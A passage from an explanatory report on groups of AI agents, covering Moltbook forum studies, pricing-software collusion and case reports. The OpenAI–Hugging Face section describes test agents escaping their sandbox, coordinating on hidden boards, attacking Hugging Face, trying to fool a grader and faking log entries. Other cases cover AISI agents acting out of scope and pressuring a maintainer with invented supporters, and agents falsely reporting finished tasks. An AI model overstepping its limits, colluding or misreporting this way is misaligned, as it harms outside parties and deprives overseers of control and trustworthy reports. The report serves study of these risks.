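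Agents also seldom reply to those who reply to them. Three studies, including Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), measured reciprocity, which is the share of links that run in both directions. A link runs from agent A to agent B if A has commented on one of B's posts.

| Study | Period | Comments collected | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 192,410 | About 1% |
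| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Incomplete samples make reciprocity look lower than it is, because they may omit the comment that completes a pair. Li's sample covered only 11.6% of the comments posted in its period, and Price and colleagues collected at most 100 comments per post. The third figure is therefore probably the best, but it is still far below the 30% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Reddit.

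They also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. This matters for feedback loops because an error can return to the agent that made it only if that agent reads what others wrote in response. On Moltbook, most influence seems to run one way, from a post to the agents that see it.

The site's instructions may explain much of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files and identified six changes. New limits on posting changed agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, but they suggest that the people who write the checklist can change how agents interact without changing the models.

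### Harmful posts and floods of spam

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. The model labelled 18.3% of them as harmful: 3.7% as toxic, 12.9% as manipulative and 1.5% as malicious, with a few left unspecified. The manipulative label is the least reliable, since human reviewers disagreed with the model about it most often. It covered flattery and anti-human rhetoric as well as false claims of authority.

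A security expert checked the malicious posts, so that figure is more reliable. Some of these posts were attempts to steal passwords, and others contained instructions for agents to run commands on their owners' computers. At a rate of 1.5%, an agent that read 50 posts at random would have about an even chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

Other definitions give very different totals. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) classed 1% of 673,127 posts as political propaganda, but they cite a smaller study that found 27% of posts harmful. Just 50 agents wrote about half of the propaganda.

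Spam was even more concentrated. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.8% of posts attracted about 10 million spam-ridden comments, roughly half of all the comments they had stored. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single operator was running a script. 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute. An average over all posts or comments may therefore reflect a few scripts more than the population of agents.

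### Whether replies amplify or dampen

Jose and colleagues also classified the comments. Under political propaganda posts, 69% of comments were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. Political propaganda posts in the sample had about eight comments each, so each led to an average of about half a political propaganda comment. That would be a loop gain of about 0.5, too low for propaganda to grow through comments.

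However, the sample contained fewer than 900,000 comments, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million over nearly the same period. If posts had several times as many comments as the sample shows, the gain could be above 1. We can more safely conclude that most replies did not repeat the propaganda than that the propaganda was bound to die out.

Negative language shows a similar pattern. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. About 30% of replies to negative text were negative and 53% were neutral, whereas 20% of all comments were negative. Negativity therefore attracted attention and spread a little, but most replies did not continue it. A program assigned the sentiment labels, and it agreed with people on 84% of 300 test items.

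Some evidence suggests that agents warn each other. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that cautionary replies were more common under posts containing instructions than under other posts. But they identified both by keywords alone. A post counted as containing instructions if it included a word such as "do", "use" or "should", and a reply counted as cautionary if it included one such as "unsafe" or "risky". A discussion of computer security would often contain both kinds of word even if no agent was correcting another. Endorsements outnumbered warnings, and the data don't show whether any agent followed an instruction or refrained because of a warning.

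Open disagreement seems to be very rare on the forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to classify arguments, and it found that comments conflicted with the post in only 0.01% of cases. In Vaid's experiments, a clear warning from a teammate could sharply reduce cheating, but that warning named the fault and the rule, and it reached agents working on the same task.

Forum posts could also affect later models trained on them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. With the most intensive training, its score on a test of avoiding common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4%, which suggests that most of the drop came from training on forum posts in general and little from AI agents having written them.

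### Can a falsehood persist indefinitely?

De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation on Moltbook can persist indefinitely and reach the entire population through its best-connected agents. They inferred this from an epidemic model published in 2001 by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, rather than observing it on Moltbook.

As in the model of Xie and colleagues, a claim spreads along each link at rate β and agents drop it at rate δ, but here agents can have different numbers of links. The claim persists if β/δ exceeds a threshold, which is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. If every agent has 10 links, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If instead 99% of agents have 5 links and 1% have 505, the average is still 10, but the average square rises to 2,575 and the threshold falls to 0.004. A few agents with many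 links can therefore sustain a claim that would otherwise die out.

In some networks, the number of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−α). If α is between 2 and 3, the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold then approaches zero, so even a claim that spreads very weakly survives.

Moltbook doesn't clearly meet these conditions. De Marzo and colleagues measured how comments are distributed over posts, and how posts and subscribers are distributed over submolts, but none of these distributions shows how many agents each agent influences. Over the full eight months, distributions with a thinner tail also fitted the comments better than a pure power law did, and a thinner tail can leave the threshold above zero.

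In the model, links also stay in place and remain active. On Moltbook, a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old one, most threads stop getting comments within hours, and many agents leave altogether. The model also lets a single exposure be enough for an agent to believe a claim, whereas a claim that needs several believing neighbours can die out while it is rare. Even if a claim survived, it would not necessarily reach everyone, because in the model a weakly spreading claim survives among only a small share of agents.

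A false claim could still persist if agents saved it to memory or kept reposting it. To test this, researchers would have to follow particular claims after their source had stopped promoting them. The closest available evidence is Li's data on popular themes. Posts about AI consciousness fell from 10.2% of the total before an outage in early February to 4.0% afterwards, and anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. However, Li followed these themes for only about a week after the outage, and a theme is not the same as a false claim. Moltbook's hubs may well help falsehoods spread, but nobody has shown that the hubs make those falsehoods permanent.

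### How much people steered

In the forum's first days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and announcing the end of humanity spread worldwide. Li argues that people were behind most of this. OpenClaw agents check the forum on a schedule, so they should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their mean. The result is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and above 1 for an agent whose posts are separated by intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours.

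Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he takes as a sign of human influence. The rest of this group were ambiguous. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

Irregular timing is weak evidence that a human intervened. An agent that checks the forum every four hours, with a one-in-five chance of posting each time, would score 0.89 without human intervention. The 44-hour outage can also raise scores. Unless the calculation leaves out that gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for twelve days would score about 1.1.

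Li uses the outage to check the method, because every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand afterwards. In the first six hours, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Over the first three days, the share of accounts with regular timing was 48%, up from 9% before the outage. Li attributes the rise to these agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the premise that every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand.

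Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, but this is weak evidence that people started the themes. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were clearly autonomous, so six accounts picked at random would include none of them 37% of the time. Two other findings are better evidence of human involvement. Journalists at *404 Media* found a security hole that let people post as any agent, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots were linked to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. It remains unknown how much of the ordinary traffic was written by people.

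Some findings don't depend on the viral stories or the spam. De Marzo and colleagues excluded the flooded posts and found the same decline in attention in seven monthly samples from February to August, long after most of the publicity. Li found that 86% of first contacts between two agents began with a comment on a new post with few votes. Both results are consistent with agents that follow a checklist, reply to what the feed shows them and move on.

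Li also argues that human influence fades within two rounds of replies. The main evidence is that replies become shorter, from 119 words in posts by human-influenced accounts to 16 words two levels down. A short reply can still repeat or act on what the post said, so length is a poor measure of influence. 10a Labs also point out that who wrote a malicious instruction matters little to the owner of an agent that reads it.

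### Petrol stations in Germany

Economists studying pricing software face a different gap in the evidence. They know who owns a petrol station but usually not whether a program sets its prices. In a study of German stations, published in its final form in 2024, Assad and colleagues inferred this from the stations' behaviour. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers could see how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They treated a station as having adopted software if several of these measures changed abruptly at about the same time. Many of these abrupt changes occurred in 2017, when the software became widely available.

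They then compared margins, the difference between the price and the wholesale cost. In the 2020 version of the study, adoption had no clear effect on margins at stations without a local competitor, but raised them by 9% on average at stations with one. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. This was the 28% rise mentioned in the first section, and it began about a year after both had adopted. In the 2024 version, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three had adopted.

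A 28% rise in the margin means a much smaller percentage rise in the price. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price.

The comparison weakens the most innocent explanation, that the software merely helped owners judge demand. If that were the reason, stations without competitors should have gained too, and so should a station that adopted the software when its rivals did not. The delay fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, though other changes in the market over that year could also have caused it.

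Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption of the software from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted it, to allow for differences between adopters and non-adopters. This removes the influence of purely local conditions. But if a brand introduced the software together with a new strategy of charging more, the method can't separate their effects. The study is therefore good evidence that competition weakened where rivals both used software, but not of what the stations' owners intended.

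### Later evidence from online shops and rented homes

In 2022, the economist Leon Musolff studied Amazon sellers who used automatic pricing. Many programs undercut the cheapest rival, which pushes prices down. But some regularly jumped back to a high price, and rivals' programs followed them up before the undercutting began again. This is the same loop as the one between the two textbook sellers in the first section, except that it has a built-in reset, and it can happen without learning or agreement.

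Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied US apartment buildings, where many landlords take rent recommendations from the same software. Buildings that used it raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, which suggests that part of its effect was to help landlords respond to demand. But a model in which users priced jointly fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own profit. They estimated the resulting markup at about $25 a month per apartment, though that figure depends on their model of what competitive rents would have been, which nobody can observe.

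### The law on shared pricing software

US and EU competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices but generally allows them to arrive at the same price independently. Shared pricing software falls between the two, because competitors may never speak to each other but still delegate their pricing decisions to the same supplier.

In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data and received recommendations based on their competitors' data. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old.

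In August 2025, a US appeals court reached a different result, holding that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each buying the same pricing software. The software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another. How a supplier handles its customers' data can therefore matter more than how many competitors it serves.

Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers software that uses competitors' data to influence prices, whether or not the data is confidential. It forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the software's recommendations. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that travel agencies could be liable if they knew their shared booking system had capped discounts and did nothing to distance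 themselves from the cap.

Price records alone rarely settle such cases, because independent sellers and conspirators can produce the same pattern of prices. Investigators need contracts, messages or the software's design to establish an agreement. Rules about confidential data don't cover every case either, since Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny using only a public list. When each seller runs its own program and reads only public prices, there may be no agreement for a court to find, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

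## Case reports: incidents involving groups of AI agents

Investigators of an incident, unlike researchers who study a forum or a petrol market, can sometimes trace a chain of events message by message, which proves that a mechanism occurs in practice. But a case doesn't show how often such groups of agents cause harm, and it rarely includes a comparison group to show what the same agents would have done alone.

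### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which it must use to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes could all download software from one shared store, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. They used these messages to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of information about the test.

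The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report from the company, and an outside investigation by two employees of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Together the accounts give this sequence:

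| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the store, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
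| 8 July | Agents set up a new board by a different method |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11–12 July | Hundreds of agents take part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the connection and makes it public |

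About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

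After the first board was erased, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but agents rebuilt the board two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The research model had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together and that further training reinforced it, which would explain why deleting the messages did not stop it.

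### What the agents shared

Agents posted credentials, tools, results of failed experiments and notes for their successors. The agent that started the new board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a hub, though no one had designed one. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

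The agents also shared a false belief about how they were graded. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. But the published paper on ExploitGym describes a stricter check, which tests whether the agent used the intended flaw, and agents that had read about it told the others that a correct flag was not enough. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so to learn more about the stricter check.

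Other errors on the board did not last. When sandboxes restarted unexpectedly, agents first blamed a lack of memory, then dropped the idea after others reported restarts with memory to spare. When one agent disappeared after a risky experiment, others warned against repeating it. Agents could check claims about restarts against their own experience, but an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not report how the grader had judged it. Some agents left programs behind to report on the grader, but these revealed very little.

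Many agents helped others without any benefit to their own task. Some gave up their chance of passing to run an experiment for the group, often under pressure from other agents and after concluding that they had probably failed anyway. Wijk and colleagues saw little free riding. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys that let others verify who had sent a message. The agents thus created some of the conditions that cooperation requires, but they were colluding at the expense of Hugging Face and the people running the test.

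### Did peers make the agents behave worse?

Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue the attack. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back because it thought it should not harm real systems, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the post as authorisation. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

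This suggests that peers made the agents behave worse, but agents that were already cheating may just have found each other. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were probably no more than 6% of them. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents had also misused Hugging Face credentials before the July board existed. In May, one used a stranger's exposed login to search for a file it needed.

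Selection and peer influence mostly explain different steps. Selection explains well which agents reached the board, but it explains less well why agents that wanted to pass a test joined an attack on an outside company within hours, often without a clear idea of how it would help. Still, the jump to 90% may not be due to peer influence alone, because the board gave agents a working method as well as an example.

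The agents' stated reasons also don't show how much they influenced each other. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a language model labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. Peer influence probably widened the attack, since Vaid's controlled experiments show that agents copy cheating. To measure by how much, researchers would have to run agents with the same tasks and budgets but no board.

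The board made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical." Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a hijacked system, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. But none of the agents tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it. An agent that only declines to join does little to weaken the feedback loop, because the others never hear its objection.

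### Missing safeguards and open disputes

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Agents were therefore less likely to meet a refusal than in a public product. OpenAI also wasn't running the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often released products would behave this way, but better evidence about tests inside AI companies, where developers often remove safeguards on purpose.

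OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much blame it deserves. The company calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, argue that OpenAI repeatedly failed to monitor, detect and respond over two months, although the agents were writing in something close to English. The timeline supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the June alert to the message board and decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

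The accounts also seem to conflict over whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the entries were small and obvious tests. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their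 account of the agents' motives is less certain than their count of agents on the board, which is fairly solid because it comes from a simple text search.

### Test runs that helped later ones

Agents don't need to run at the same time to cooperate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, which had internet access and no hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

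One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts and files, which later agents found and followed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details so that other agents could use them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code by inventing several people who supported it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

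Unlike most incident reports, this one gives the total number of runs. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs went out of bounds. But these figures are not a reliable base rate even for this test, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

Cooperation also doesn't explain why the first agent misbehaved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. AISI could not yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. It planned a review by METR, and Anthropic said it would also examine the transcripts.

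### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents as personal assistants, with email accounts, a shared chat server and lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

The failures included unsafe practices and defamatory claims that spread from one agent to another. These could easily persist because an agent could rewrite its own standing instructions, which it read again on every turn. Something it picked up in one conversation could therefore shape all later ones.

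In several cases, agents also falsely reported that they had finished a task. For example, they claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Another agent that relied on such a report would start from a false belief, even though nobody had set out to deceive it.

A loop could also start from an ordinary request. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered. It stopped only after they restricted it to unread mail.

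Shapira and colleagues argue that a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let agents take messages from people their owners don't trust. Humans prompted most of what the agents did. The cases are therefore good evidence that these failures can happen in a working system, but they don't show how a group of agents behaves when nobody is trying to break it.

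### Crawlers that overload websites

Automated programs can also overuse a shared resource without contact with each other. AI companies use crawlers, programs that download web pages, to collect training data and answer users' questions. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler had knocked out the website of Triplegangers, a company with seven employees that sells 3D scans of people. The crawler had sent tens of thousands of requests from about 600 internet addresses. In *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, described a crawler with a bug that made it download the same files repeatedly. The crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, which cost Read the Docs over $5,000.

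The crawlers could cause this without copying one another. A company that runs a crawler has little reason to notice the damage, because it gets the data while the website pays for the traffic. When several companies do the same, their requests add up, much as in Anthropic's job-queue test. A website can limit the requests it accepts from each address, but that does little against a crawler that uses 600 addresses. The limit has to apply to the company behind the crawler, which requires crawlers to identify their owners truthfully.
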